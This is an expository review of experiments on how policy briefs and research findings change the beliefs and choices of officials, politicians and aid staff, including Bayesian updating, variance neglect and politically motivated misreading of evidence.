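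Of the participants who had intended to tell someone and who answered after a week, 60% said they had done so (84 of 141). Nine of the 26 who had planned to change a policy or practice said they had changed one. The placebo group, who had read about something else, reported policy changes at the same rate. A think tank that surveyed only its own readers would have lacked this comparison and could have published the numbers as proof of influence.

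The interviews illustrate what sharing and policy change meant in practice. One man sent the brief to 22 colleagues because his organisation also writes briefs and he thought this one was a good example. A lecturer in Malaysia adjusted her recommendations on food security, and a researcher in Nigeria revised the questions that an agriculture ministry used in its evaluations. Interviewees had completed only changes they could make without anyone's permission. Three people who had needed colleagues to agree to a larger change had made no progress, and they blamed bureaucracy, entrenched attitudes and fixed programme cycles.

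Some readers acted against the brief's caution. The head of a Malawian NGO used the brief to help develop a new way of giving bio-fortified food to children, partly to judge for himself whether it worked. Another small NGO, which had known little about bio-fortification, started developing a programme around it and thought it might become a major theme of its work. The brief introduced these readers to a promising idea, and its warning that the idea was unproven seems to have mattered less to them.

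Women were less likely than men to say they would act, and they found the brief less convincing. Participants who felt they had influence over local government were more likely to act. *What makes a policy brief stick?* (Chapoy 2012) therefore suggests that targeting "movers and shakers" could help. But the trial did not randomize gender or influence, and people who call themselves influential may simply do more, or say they do. The researchers did check whether men were more likely to claim falsely that they knew the fictitious expert, and found no difference.

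### Did the expert's name matter?

All three versions of the brief changed readers' opinions by similar amounts, so neither the opinion piece nor Haddad's name had a detectable effect on what readers believed. However, Beynon and colleagues report a "clear" authority effect on readers' intention to send the brief to someone else. They also report that both versions with an opinion piece made readers more likely to plan to tell someone about the message.

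Their table doesn't match this. In the column for sending the brief, readers of the opinion piece credited to Haddad score slightly lower than the placebo group (by 0.05). The positive figure of 0.37 is in the next column, for telling someone. The effect shared by both opinion pieces is in the column for writing a blog post, although the simple averages for blogging are nearly identical in the placebo and treatment groups (1.47 and 1.48).

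It is probably the case that the text correctly reports what the researchers found and the table's column headings are misaligned. Another table in the same report lists the eleven actions in a different order, with reading the full study second. With that order, the numbers here match the text, because the 0.37 belongs to sending the brief and the shared effect belongs to telling someone.

The 0.37 difference still doesn't show that the name mattered, because it is between readers of Haddad's signed piece and the placebo group, who read about the Millennium Development Goals. The relevant comparison is with readers of the same piece without his name, who scored 0.15 above the placebo group. The gap between the signed and unsigned versions is 0.22, with a standard error of roughly 0.16, so chance could easily explain it. The evidence is stronger for including an opinion piece, signed or not,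 because readers of either version with one were more inclined to tell someone than readers of the basic brief. Even this is one finding among 33 comparisons (eleven actions for each of three versions).

Haddad was also an odd choice for testing whether a sender's authority sways this audience, since only about a fifth of participants knew his work. Of seven interviewees who had received his signed piece, three had never heard of him, and two of those couldn't remember the piece. The two who felt his name had affected their reading were those who knew him and his work best. A sender whom most readers recognised might well have had a larger effect. Later trials have tested the effect of the messenger more directly.

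The researchers' account of the result changed. On Think Tanks reported from a March 2012 seminar, where the team presented its first findings, that Haddad's opinion made only a small and statistically insignificant difference to whether people passed the brief on. By August the researchers were calling the effect "clear". Fisher (2012) told IDS's readers in *Can a policy brief be an effective tool for policy influence?* that the "Haddad effect" influenced some intended actions but not beliefs. A blog at the Inter-American Development Bank (IDB) didn't distinguish between actions and beliefs, and advised that a brief has more impact when it includes an opinion from an authoritative source. This trial is weak evidence for that advice, though the advice may still be good.

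### Who was left to answer

Of the original 807 participants, 412 (51%) answered the first questionnaire after the brief, 262 (32%) answered the one a week later and 233 (29%) answered the one after three months. The trial ran over the northern summer, and spam filters caught some of the emails. When the researchers interviewed ten people who had stopped responding after the first follow-up, most said they had been busy, had not seen the next invitation or thought they had already answered it.

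Beynon and colleagues point out that all four groups shrank at a similar rate, so dropouts should not have biased the comparison much. This holds only if similar people left each group, which was not entirely the case. Academics were more likely than others to drop out of the group with the basic brief and less likely to drop out of the group with the unnamed opinion piece. The researchers therefore ended up comparing groups that differed slightly from the ones they had randomly assigned. Across the whole trial, people who worked on agriculture or nutrition, the readers with the firmest views, were more likely to stay. If anything, this would make the brief look less persuasive than it was.

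By three months, only 55 to 64 people remained in each group, so the researchers rightly decline to say whether the new opinions lasted. The trial's best result, the jump in the number of people with an opinion, shows only what readers thought minutes after reading, and nobody knows whether they still thought it when a decision came up.

### The critics

The trial annoyed some of the people whose work it was meant to help. On Think Tanks' *A policy brief is a piece of paper* (2012) argued that communications staff already knew what it found, and that the money could have paid an expert to work at a think tank in a developing country for a year. (3ie gave IDS £28,500, which did not cover the time of the researchers outside IDS.) Kirsty Newman replied that the results matched her suspicions too, but that plenty of organisations still treat publishing a brief as the final goal of their communications.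 Her reply seems right, because funders would not have kept asking for briefs as proof of influence if it had been obvious that briefs rarely shift existing views.

A better objection is that few people have a political stake in home gardens. The critic would have preferred a brief on free trade, mining or water privatisation, where research conflicts with ideology. Fewer officials would answer "don't know" on those subjects, so fewer could form a first opinion from a brief. The trial's most favourable result probably does not apply to such topics.

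The same critic argued, less convincingly, that it was pointless to measure people who knew nothing beforehand, because they would of course believe what they read, and briefs are for the informed. But officials have to deal with many subjects on which they have no settled view, and a brief that gives them a roughly accurate first impression is useful. Nor was it certain that uninformed readers would come to believe what the brief said, given how many readers misreported its message.

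Chapoy, one of the four researchers, conceded much of the rest, including that the sample was unrepresentative and that nobody would rely on a brief alone. Neither side discussed how coarsely the trial measured belief. A reader would tick "strong" whether they were certain that the evidence was strong or only guessing. If the brief made a reader much less sure, but still inclined to say "strong", the questionnaire recorded no change.

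## How officials weigh a summary of research findings

Later researchers measured belief more precisely than the 2012 trial did. They asked people for numbers, such as how many more children a programme would bring into school, and some also asked how sure people were of their estimates. These answers let researchers compare how much people change their beliefs after reading a result with how much they should.

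### How far a reader should move

The usual standard comes from Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Economists call the belief a person holds beforehand the prior and the belief afterwards the posterior. Belief updating is the move from one to the other. When both the prior and the study's error follow a bell curve, the posterior mean is an average of the prior mean and the study's estimate. Each counts in proportion to one over its variance, which is the square of its standard deviation:

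posterior mean = (prior mean ÷ prior variance + study estimate ÷ study variance) ÷ (1 ÷ prior variance + 1 ÷ study variance)

Suppose an official expects a job-training scheme to raise employment by 10 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 5, so she sees about a two-in-three chance that the true effect is between 5 and 15. She then reads a brief about a study that estimated a rise of only 2 points. How much she should revise her expectation depends on the study's standard error, which measures how far its estimate would typically differ from the true effect by chance.

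| | Precise study | Imprecise study |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 2.5 | 10 |
| 95% confidence interval | −2.9 to 6.9 | −17.6 to 21.6 |
| Weight on her prior (1 ÷ 25) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on the study | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Study's share of the total weight | 80% | 20% |
| Where she should end up | 3.6 | 8.4 |

An official who ignores the confidence interval and always goes halfway ends up at 6 in both cases. That is 2.4 points too optimistic after the precise study and 2.4 points too pessimistic after the imprecise one. Giving precise and imprecise estimates nearly the same weight is called variance neglect.

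By the same formula, an official who barely changes her estimate may be reasonable. If she had been very sure of her 10-point estimate, with a standard deviation of 1, even the precise study should have lowered it only to 8.9. She may have been wrong to be so sure, but that is a fault in her prior, not in how she read the brief. The formula also assumes that the study is an unbiased measure of what the scheme would do in her district. If the study took place in another country, or she suspects that researchers publish only their best results, she should give it less weight than the formula does.

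### Good news and wide intervals

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, compared 400 people with this standard. They recruited them through workshops, video calls and a table near the cafeteria at the headquarters of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About 85 were policymakers, a term Vivalt and Coville use for programme officers, evaluation specialists and mid-level staff in government ministries, but not elected politicians. The rest were researchers or aid agency staff. Most of the government staff were at week-long workshops on planning evaluations, so they were probably keener on research than their colleagues at home. Vivalt and Coville defend studying this group, arguing that senior policymakers often lack time to read research and rely on briefings from people like these.

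Participants considered hypothetical programmes that paid families to keep their children in school or provided school meals. They knew that 90% of children were already enrolled. With an interviewer beside them, they used sliders to show how likely they thought each of a range of effects on enrolment was. They then saw a bar chart with the results of two more studies and set the sliders again. The researchers randomly placed one of the new results two percentage points above or below the participant's prediction, and randomly varied whether the chart showed narrow intervals, wide intervals or none. This let them calculate how much weight each participant gave the new results.

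People gave more weight to good news than to bad. The difference was about 17 percentage points when the researchers excluded only the most extreme answers. Among people whose final estimate fell between their prior and the new data, as an average of the two would, the difference was about 8 points and could have been due to chance. Only 55% of answers fell in that range. The rest overshot the new data or moved away from it, so the measurements were noisy.

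The evidence that professionals neglect variance is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. In one of three tests, a wide interval reduced the weight professionals gave a study by about 12 points less than it should have. In another, the shortfall was 7 points and not statistically significant, and in the third, the reduction was slightly larger than it should have been. Vivalt and Coville's comparison group of online workers neglected variance in all three tests, and the professionals did not differ significantly from them. The professionals therefore probably neglect variance too, but this experiment alone would not prove it.

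Participants did notice the intervals. In another part of the survey, 308 of them divided a sum of money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out one person's choices. Those who saw wide intervals around the results for cash transfers gave 8.4 percentage points less of the money to cash transfers and 5.7 points more to research. Uncertainty seems to have made them less willing to fund a programme, even if it did not make them hold on to their earlier estimate.

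Neither bias distorts a single judgement much. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six new studies, about as many as exist on a typical question in development economics. That person would expect an effect of 4.5 points, where a perfect Bayesian would expect 4.1. The overconfidence is more serious. The participant would be 95% sure that the effect lay within a range 2.2 points wide, when that range should be 3.2 points wide. Someone this overconfident will be slow to correct a wrong estimate when a better study appears.

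The three groups differed more in their starting beliefs than in how they updated. Government staff expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, though they said they knew the programmes less well. Their optimism was defensible. In 36 real studies of payments to families, the average gain in enrolment was 4.4 points (counting only results between 0 and 10), and the staff's guesses were spread out much like those results. As a group they were right about how widely effects vary, but each was too sure of their own figure. Government staff also appeared to respond more strongly to good news than researchers did, but the sample included so few of them that the difference could easily be due to chance.

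### Brazilian mayors and the size of a study

Most of those participants advise the people who decide. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, reached the deciders themselves. At 14 conferences in 2017 and 2018, they recruited 764 officials from 579 Brazilian municipalities, half of them mayors and most of the others local legislators or heads of municipal departments. (The same team ran a separate experiment on whether mayors adopt a policy after hearing the evidence for it.)

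Each official worked alone on a tablet for about half an hour and predicted how much a programme for young children would raise cognitive skills in his or her own municipality. The researchers explained that an extra year of high school in Brazil is associated with a gain of 0.2 standard deviations in test scores. On average, officials expected the programme to raise cognitive skills by 0.42 standard deviations, about twice that gain.

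The tablet then offered each official the result of one of four real trials, described only by place and sample size. Two were small (130 children in Jamaica and 123 in Michigan) and two were large (1,420 in Colombia and 4,667 across the United States). Each official had 100 tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States and named the most tickets he or she would give up to see the result. The computer then drew a price, and the official bought the result if the price was no higher than the bid. The price was usually zero, so between 80% and 90% of officials saw the result whatever they had bid, and the researchers could observe how even uninterested officials responded.

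Officials bid 45 tickets on average, worth roughly $36 by the researchers' estimate, and 99% bid something. They bid about 9% more for large studies than for small ones. The bids suggest real curiosity, but officials had been given the tickets and may have wanted to look interested in research. It would be a stronger sign if they spent municipal money or an afternoon finding the same study.

When officials updated their beliefs after seeing a study's result, they gave the result about a third of the weight and their earlier belief two-thirds. They gave a second study about 30% less weight than the first, which makes sense because the first had already informed them. They gave a large study more weight than a small one (46% versus 33%), but gave studies from Colombia and Jamaica no more weight than studies from the United States.

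Hjort and colleagues find suggestive evidence that officials underreact to sample size. If precision depends only on the number of children in a study, officials should have given the Colombian study 10.9 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their prior beliefs. They gave it 1.8 times as much. They should have given the national American study 37.9 times as much weight as the one in Michigan, but gave it 5.4 times as much.

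The officials may have neglected sample size, but they may also have sensibly doubted that any foreign trial could tell them much about their own towns. An official in Brazil wants to know what the programme would do in her town, and a larger sample in Colombia doesn't make Colombia more like Brazil. Suppose the programme's true effect varies from place to place with a standard deviation of 0.18. By the usual approximation for a trial with two equal groups, a perfect Bayesian would then give the Colombian study only about 1.8 times the weight of the Jamaican one, just as the officials did. For the two American studies, a standard deviation of 0.08 would be enough to explain the officials' weighting. Effects could easily vary that much between programmes run by different people in different countries.

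Vivalt and Coville avoided most of this problem by telling participants to treat the new results as replications of studies on the same programme, though a few participants may still have been thinking about differences between places.

### The officials who did not move

Individual responses varied widely around the averages. About 28% of the Brazilian officials did not change their estimate, 43% moved part of the way to the study's result, 13% moved past it, and 15% moved away from it.

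That 28% probably overstates the share of officials with closed minds. The tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1, so an official whose estimate rose from 0.46 to 0.54 would have entered 0.5 both times. Someone who started 0.1 away from the study's result and gave it a third of the weight would have moved their estimate by about 0.03, which the tablet could not record. The same rounding would make some officials appear to overreact. Some of the 28% may also have been tired or in a hurry, though the tablet checked that they had at least registered the result.

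A few officials may have been so confident in their prior beliefs that no study could change them. That fits poorly with their willingness to pay for the results, although people sometimes pay for information they expect to confirm what they think. The experiment can't separate these groups. It also collected officials' estimates only minutes after they saw the result, so it can't show how many of those who changed their estimates still held the new ones a month later.

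### Why only one experiment found a good-news bias

Hjort and colleagues also gave officials both good and bad news. The study's result was good news for officials who had predicted a lower one and bad news for those who had predicted a higher one. Officials gave good news only 2 percentage points more weight than bad news. Hjort and colleagues conclude that officials treated the two alike, unlike the participants in Vivalt and Coville's study.

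The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the difference between the two estimates is not quite statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval around those 2 points runs from about −11 to 15, and the interval around Vivalt and Coville's 17 points runs from about 5 to 29.

The Brazilian experiment could also have hidden a bias toward good news. Its large trials happened to find smaller effects than its small ones, so most of the bad news came from large trials. Officials' average predictions fell after they saw the Colombian and national American results and rose after they saw those from Jamaica and Michigan. Because officials trusted large studies more, they had a good reason to give bad news extra weight, which could have cancelled out the bias. Vivalt and Coville avoided this problem by choosing good or bad news at random and varying the intervals separately.

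Hjort and colleagues saw this difficulty and repeated the test separately for each size of study. Officials then gave good news about 10 points more weight among the small studies and 12 points more among the large ones. Both estimates are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but they are close to the lower of Vivalt and Coville's two estimates. The Brazilian result therefore does not prove that elected officials are even-handed. They may still be somewhat more even-handed than ministry staff, or people may take real studies more seriously than hypothetical ones. A trial that gave elected officials good and bad news from studies of the same size would help to settle this.

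### A large effect crowds out the rest

These experiments showed people only one or two facts about a study. A real summary also covers how and where researchers ran the study, what it cost, and whether anyone has repeated it. To find out which of these facts matter to readers, researchers use choice experiments, in which people compare pairs of invented studies whose features vary at random.

In *Evidence-Based Decisions and Education Policymakers*, Nakajima (2021) ran an experiment with 2,079 leaders and administrators in American state and local education agencies. They chose which of two studies of charter schools (publicly funded schools independent of the local district) would be more useful for a decision. Raising the sample from 500 to 2,000 students made them 10.9 percentage points more likely to pick a study, and raising the number of sites from one to ten added 14.0 points. They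 also preferred studies from places with poverty rates like their own. But it made almost no difference whether the researchers had compared students who won and lost an admission lottery or simply compared charter students with other students.

Overlooking the lottery is a serious mistake because families who apply to charter schools may differ from families who don't. A lottery removes that difference, whereas a larger sample only measures it more precisely. Federal law also directs these agencies to treat experiments as the strongest evidence. Respondents who scored higher on a test of scientific reasoning favoured the lottery study slightly more, which suggests that many of the others did not understand why the lottery mattered.

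Nakajima did not show respondents what the invented studies had found. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026), from the People Lab at Harvard, included the findings, and they outweighed everything else. The researchers surveyed 1,713 American city and county employees in November 2025. Each employee compared pairs of programmes for reducing evictions, youth crime or staff burnout. The programmes were described by up to 15 features, and the employee could recommend one of each pair or neither.

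| Change in the description | Effect on the chance of a recommendation (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Large effect instead of none | +28 |
| Favourable instead of unfavourable political conditions | +8.9 |
| Low cost instead of high cost | +5.7 |
| Fits existing processes instead of needing new ones | +5.4 |
| Statistically significant instead of not | +4.2 |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | +3.2 |
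| Randomized experiment instead of focus groups | +2.2 (could be chance) |

Respondents gave a large effect as much weight when it came from a focus group as when it came from a randomized experiment. They also rated programmes with large effects as better evaluated, by about a third of a standard deviation, although the researchers had assigned the evaluation method at random. Spohn and colleagues call this a halo effect. The inference is bad because small and careless studies are more likely to produce very large effects by accident.

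This helps explain why sample size mattered a good deal to Nakajima's respondents and hardly at all here. Her respondents judged studies without knowing the results, while these employees saw a result in every table. People may stop caring about a study's quality once they see an impressive number. Information overload seems a less likely explanation, because in pilots Spohn and colleagues found no systematic difference between tables with fewer than 10 features and tables with more than 20.

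Employees also responded to how the result was worded. In the eviction example, the invented city had an eviction rate of 6%, and a large effect brought it down to 4.5%. A writer can describe that as a fall of 1.5 percentage points, half a standard deviation or 25%. Describing a large effect as a percentage change raised employees' likelihood of recommending the programme by more than 10 percentage points compared with either of the other descriptions. All three are accurate, but readers will respond more to the choice of unit than to whether the trial had 20 people or 5,000.

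The study has serious limits. The researchers emailed almost 228,000 employees, and fewer than 1% responded. Of those who responded, only 2.5% were elected, and 72% were Democrats or leaned that way. They were also recommending a scheme for a fictional city, so they risked nothing if it failed.

Elected politicians seem to do much the same, however. *Can Politicians Discriminate Between Good and Bad Evidence?* reports three experiments with 3,500 mayors and councillors in six Western democracies. On average, they regarded unrepresentative samples, imprecise estimates and mere correlations as less informative than better evidence. Yet most still treated unreliable evidence as informative, and good and bad evidence persuaded them equally when the reported effect was large. More professionalised politicians were no better at telling good evidence from bad.

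*Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases*, by Bergan, Amakoh and Carnahan, is more encouraging. It reports that strong research can shift officials' views and that weak evidence rarely does. The two accounts are compatible if the weak evidence in their study did not come with a very large effect, but that is only a guess. Keeble (2026) has registered a trial, *Do Policymakers Distinguish Correlation from Causation?*, which should help but has no results yet. Up to 250 policymakers will rate summaries of the same hospital scheme, based either on a correlation or on random assignment.

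Spohn and colleagues conclude instead that researchers leave out what policymakers want. They had a language model check 15,995 research documents and found that fewer than 12% discussed political context and about 30% gave costs, while 88% described the evaluation method. Adding a programme's cost to a brief is good advice. They also list replication among the neglected subjects that policymakers value most, but that is more doubtful. Employees favoured a programme when a repeat of the study found a *larger* effect, but not when it found the same one, so this looks like the same preference for large numbers.

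### Explaining how researchers got the number

If readers overlook how a study was done because nobody has told them why it matters, a short explanation might help. Nakajima tested this in a second experiment with the same education staff. She described an urban school district modelled on Boston's and asked them to predict how much its charter schools would raise maths scores. On average, they predicted a gain of 0.03 standard deviations, which is close to zero.

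She then divided them at random into four groups. The first got no information, and the second saw a forecast of 0.04 from other education policymakers. The third saw researchers' average estimate of 0.25 from lottery studies of urban charter schools. The fourth saw the same estimate with a brief, plain account of how researchers had used admission lotteries to reach it.

At first, staff gave the researchers' estimate about 35% of the weight whether or not they had read the explanation, and gave their peers' forecast 25%. Six weeks later, Nakajima sent a survey that looked unrelated and asked for the prediction again at the end. Staff who had seen only the estimate now gave it 7.2% of the weight, while those who had also read the explanation gave it 20.2%. When she asked what had shaped their views on charter schools, 35% of the group with the explanation mentioned research, compared with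 18% of those who had received no information.

This is one of the more useful results for anyone writing a brief, partly because the two versions looked equally persuasive on the day. Most trials of briefs stop at that point, as the 2012 trial effectively did, and would have shown no benefit from the explanation. People who saw only the number may have repeated it back without believing it, as Nakajima suspects, or they may have believed it and then forgotten it. An explanation could help with either problem by giving readers a reason to believe the figure and a way to remember it.

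The lasting change was still small. A weight of 20% moves an average reader's estimate from 0.03 to about 0.07, whereas researchers who later evaluated the real expansion in Boston found an effect of 0.22. Respondents also said they were very unsure of their first guesses, and the researchers' estimate was precise. If those answers are taken at face value, a Bayesian should have adopted almost all of the estimate, with some allowance for differences between cities. The explanation also didn't change how high respondents ranked charter schools among their own agencies' priorities. Nakajima tested only one explanation on one topic, where the lottery is unusually easy to describe.

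### Making results easier to compare

Some information is hard to use even when readers understand and believe it. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact*, Toma and Bell (2022) asked 191 senior US federal civil servants for the highest cost at which they would still recommend funding each of a set of invented programmes. The descriptions said how many people each programme reached, how long its benefits lasted, and whether it changed an outcome that mattered in itself or only a step towards one.

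These facts combine into a single measure of impact. Take a health programme that reaches a million people and gets an extra 10% of them to click on an advertisement for a community group. One in 100 of those extra people joins the group, and the benefit lasts a year. The programme helps 1,000 people for a year (1,000,000 × 0.10 × 0.01 × 1). If it costs $3 million, that is $3,000 per person helped.

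Toma and Bell varied a programme's stated impact by factors of 10, 100 or 1,000. Participants' valuations rose far less than the impact did, with an elasticity of 0.33, so they valued a programme with 1,000 times the impact only about ten times as much. Ordinary Americans were even less sensitive to impact, with an elasticity of 0.21.

Two simple aids made the civil servants' valuations more sensitive to impact. Showing two versions of a programme side by side raised their elasticity by 0.26. Printing the yearly cost per beneficiary beside each possible price raised it by 0.20, though participants could already have calculated this cost from the numbers they had. A thousandfold difference in impact would multiply the valuation by about 60 with the side-by-side display and about 40 with the cost per beneficiary. In the experiment with the public, using both aids together roughly doubled the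 gain.

A civil servant may have good reasons not to pay 1,000 times as much for 1,000 times the impact, since budgets are limited and launching any programme brings some credit regardless of its size. But those reasons applied equally with and without the aids, so at least part of the insensitivity must have come from the difficulty of the sums. The side-by-side display showed the same programme twice with one feature changed, which probably made it clear to participants what the researchers wanted them to notice, and the printed cost per person gave a similar hint. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from participants cooperating with the experiment, and that part may not carry over to a meeting where nobody has set out the options side by side.

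It is unclear whether experience also makes officials more sensitive to impact, as these aids do. Toma and Bell (2022) report that participants with more experience of this kind of decision were more sensitive to impact. But self-reported experience with evaluation made no difference, according to *How sensitive are policymakers to impact?*, a later World Bank blog post on the research.

For uncertainty, the closest equivalent to a cost per person may be the sample size. Vivalt and Coville had 877 online workers bid tokens for studies that would help them win a prize for an accurate guess. Based on their priors, the workers should have bid about 40 tokens for the most precise study and 5 for the least precise. They bid 22 and 17 when they saw confidence intervals, and 26 and 15 when they saw sample sizes that conveyed the same precision, which was closer but still far from what they should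 have bid. They also bid more for a 99% confidence interval than for the matching 95% one, though both contained the same information, so many of them evidently did not know what a confidence interval was.

Nobody has repeated that test with officials, who might do better. But most politicians have little statistical training, so a writer would be unwise to rely on an interval in brackets to convey uncertainty. With one more sentence, the writer can give the number of people studied and say in words how far off the estimate could be.

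Vivalt and Coville also gave their professional participants more statistics about a set of results, including the range containing the middle half of the results. The participants then shifted their beliefs further towards the new data. This is useful for a writer who fears that readers will ignore a finding, but a larger shift is an improvement only if the data justify it.

Teaching officials to read evidence is a more ambitious remedy. In an experiment Pereira reports in *How to Increase Demand for Evidence in Policymaking*, researchers offered randomly chosen local politicians a course on using evidence in policy. The course raised both their statistical literacy and the amount they would pay for evidence, but political constraints still affected how they used it.

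## When the evidence runs against an official's politics or earlier view

An official's party, voters and past speeches may all favour one answer on rent control or the minimum wage, but not on home gardens. The official may then engage in motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion suits one's politics or earlier view. Unlike variance neglect, motivated reasoning affects only people who care what the answer is.

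Experiments have produced mixed results on how strongly officials resist unwelcome evidence. Danish councillors often misread simple tables when they disliked the answer, while American officials shifted their beliefs towards the evidence even when it clashed with their party's usual view.

### Danish councillors and the satisfaction tables

In November 2014, researchers emailed all 2,445 of Denmark's city councillors, and 954 (39%) took part in a survey. Danish councils run schools, roads and elder care, and regularly decide whether to pay private companies to do this work, an issue the country's parties have argued about for decades. The researchers first asked councillors whether they preferred public or private suppliers. Later they showed each councillor a table of invented figures on how many people were satisfied with two schools, or with two suppliers of road maintenance, and asked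 which performed better.

The tables gave numbers of people, so councillors had to work out the percentages themselves. In the school version, 84% of parents were satisfied with one school and 75% with the other, so there was only one right answer. Some councillors saw the schools labelled A and B, while others saw the same figures with one school labelled public and the other private.

With the neutral labels, between 73% and 77% of councillors answered correctly, and their politics made no clear difference. With the real labels, councillors at the end of the attitude scale that the figures favoured were right an estimated 84% to 98% of the time, compared with 38% to 61% for those at the opposite end. This pattern was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons. Guessing would be right half the time, so at least some of the errors came from something other than weak arithmetic.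 Ordinary Danes who took the same test showed about as much bias.

Councillors can't justify these errors by their experience with real schools, because they were told that the figures were invented and asked to judge only from the table. Some may have relied on the label to avoid doing the sums, which is less stubborn than defending a belief but leads to the same mistake.

In another experiment, the councillors compared a public and a private rehabilitation centre using results for one, three or five kinds of injury. Every set of results favoured the same centre, with success rates of about 83% and 75%. When the private centre did better, the gap in accuracy between its strongest supporters and opponents was 28 percentage points with one set of results and 50 points with five, although the team had expected more evidence to reduce the bias. The gap widened mainly because councillors who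 liked the result read it more accurately when they had more sets, while those who disliked it did about as badly with five as with one.

This is weak evidence that additional information makes politicians more biased, because only the comparison between one and five sets of results was statistically significant, and only when the private centre did better. The safer conclusion is that the extra results did not noticeably help the councillors who most needed persuading. A writer should not count on winning over an opponent by adding four more studies to a brief.

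Dahlmann and Petersen are more hopeful about the long run. In *Politicians reject evidence that conflicts with their beliefs*, they argue that few Danish politicians could stay credible enough to win elections if they kept denying unambiguous evidence. That may be true, but an experiment lasting a few minutes can't test it.

### Asking politicians to justify their answers

Having to explain a judgement makes people more careful in many settings, so it might also reduce political bias. Researchers tested this on 889 Danish councillors and a sample of the public, using a similar table about two suppliers of elder care. They told some participants in advance that they would have to write an argument for their answer that they could use in a discussion with someone who disagreed. The table below shows the estimated share of correct answers among people at the two ends of the attitude scale.

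| | Result suited their view most | Result suited their view least |
|---|---|---|
| Councillors | 92% | 57% |
| Councillors who had to justify their answer | 98% | 44% |
| Public | 83% | 32% |
| Public who had to justify their answer | 81% | 47% |

The requirement widened the gap among councillors from 35 to 54 percentage points. It seems to have narrowed the gap among the public, though that change could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

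The councillors were making an effort. In a separate experiment in 2016, those who had to justify their answer spent an average of 29 seconds looking at figures on two schools, compared with 24 seconds for the others. They seem to have used some of the extra effort to build a case. In the elder-care experiment, experienced councillors tended to cite the satisfaction figures when they liked them, and otherwise to bring up matters not in the table, such as fairness or staff training.

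The requirement increased bias only among councillors who had been in office for at least five years, and had no detectable effect on those first elected a year earlier. The researchers suggest that politicians learn on the job to defend a fixed position, because voters punish inconsistency. This is plausible, but the researchers did not design the study to test it, and politicians who win several elections may differ from newcomers in other ways.

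The elder-care experiment used the same 2,445 councillors in the same weeks as the first set of experiments, so it is not independent confirmation that Danish politicians misread unwelcome figures. Politicians and the public also rarely respond so differently. Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found a statistically significant difference between the two groups in only 19 of 162 comparisons. *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer* reports that this finding survives many further checks. Researchers should therefore repeat the justification experiment in another country before anyone draws firm lessons from it. If they get the same result, it would be a mistake to ask an experienced politician to respond to a brief in front of her opponents.

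### Aid staff and the minimum wage

We might expect staff who advise politicians to do better, since their employers require them to be impartial. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) tested 2,878 professional staff at the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development (DfID). The response rates, 43% at the World Bank and 72% at DfID, were high for this field.

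Each person saw a table with four numbers and chose which of two conclusions it supported. For some, the table showed how many patients' rashes got better or worse with and without a new skin cream. For the rest, it showed how many places saw the incomes of the poorest 40% rise or fall, with and without a minimum-wage increase by the local authorities. Both versions used the same numbers, and anyone who compared only two of the four would get the wrong answer. Among staff, 65% of those who saw the skin-cream version answered correctly, compared with 45% of those who saw the minimum-wage version.

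Banuri and colleagues attribute this difference to bias on an ideologically charged subject, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the minimum-wage question was also harder to follow. It described a decentralisation reform, barriers to migration and mobile capital, while the skin-cream question described a simple experiment on patients. Staff with no strong views about inequality could also have got the minimum-wage question wrong.

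A second comparison avoids this problem. Half of the minimum-wage tables showed that a higher minimum wage hurt the poor, and half showed that it helped them. Staff who most wanted more equal incomes were 6.3 percentage points less likely than neutral colleagues to read the tables correctly when they showed harm. Those who most wanted larger income differences were 7.2 points less likely to read them correctly when they showed a benefit. Views on inequality made no detectable difference to how staff read the skin-cream tables.

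Staff did misread evidence in line with their politics, but only modestly. Their accuracy differed by about 13 or 14 points between the two ends of the ten-point inequality scale, compared with at least 28 for the Danish councillors. Civil servants may be less partisan than politicians. But the staff were asked a general question about inequality, which is a poor guide to what someone thinks of the minimum wage, whereas the Danish councillors were asked directly about public and private suppliers. The cruder measure would make the staff's bias look smaller than it was.

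Staff with economics degrees and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test read both the skin-cream and minimum-wage tables more accurately. However, the gap in accuracy between the two tables was not clearly smaller for economists than for other staff.

Discussing the evidence with a colleague may help. At a retreat, 81 DfID economists answered one of the minimum-wage questions alone in the morning and again in pairs in the afternoon, and accuracy rose by 12%. Banuri and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement could come from practice, because everyone had already seen the question. Discussion did not reduce a different bias, in which people are more willing to gamble on a treatment when its results are described as deaths instead of lives saved. The researchers point out that a pair can recognise the right answer to a sum once one of them finds it, but there is no right answer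 to recognise when choosing between a safe and a risky treatment.

### Officials who followed the evidence

In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) found much less resistance in a national survey of American state and local policymakers. The survey covered three issues on which experts largely agree: needle exchanges for drug users, the safety of genetically modified food, and rent control. The expert view is more awkward for Republicans on some of these issues and for Democrats on others. All participants read a short account of each issue, and a randomly chosen group also read what experts think.

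Officials who read the expert view moved their beliefs and policy preferences towards it, whether or not it suited their party. Lee then gave the same information to people who had not yet seen it and asked for their positions again. Gaines reports in *Does expert opinion matter to politicians?* that those who had agreed least with the experts changed most.

That last result is weaker evidence than the first, randomized part of the study. Officials who already agree with the experts have little room to move closer. Some people who gave an extreme answer the first time would also have given a milder one the second time without any new information, and this part of the study had no control group to measure that. Hicks, Bondi and colleagues (2024) reran Lee's analysis in *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* and found it almost perfectly reproducible, with minor inconsistencies. This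 rules out serious errors in the calculations, but it doesn't show that a new group of officials would react the same way.

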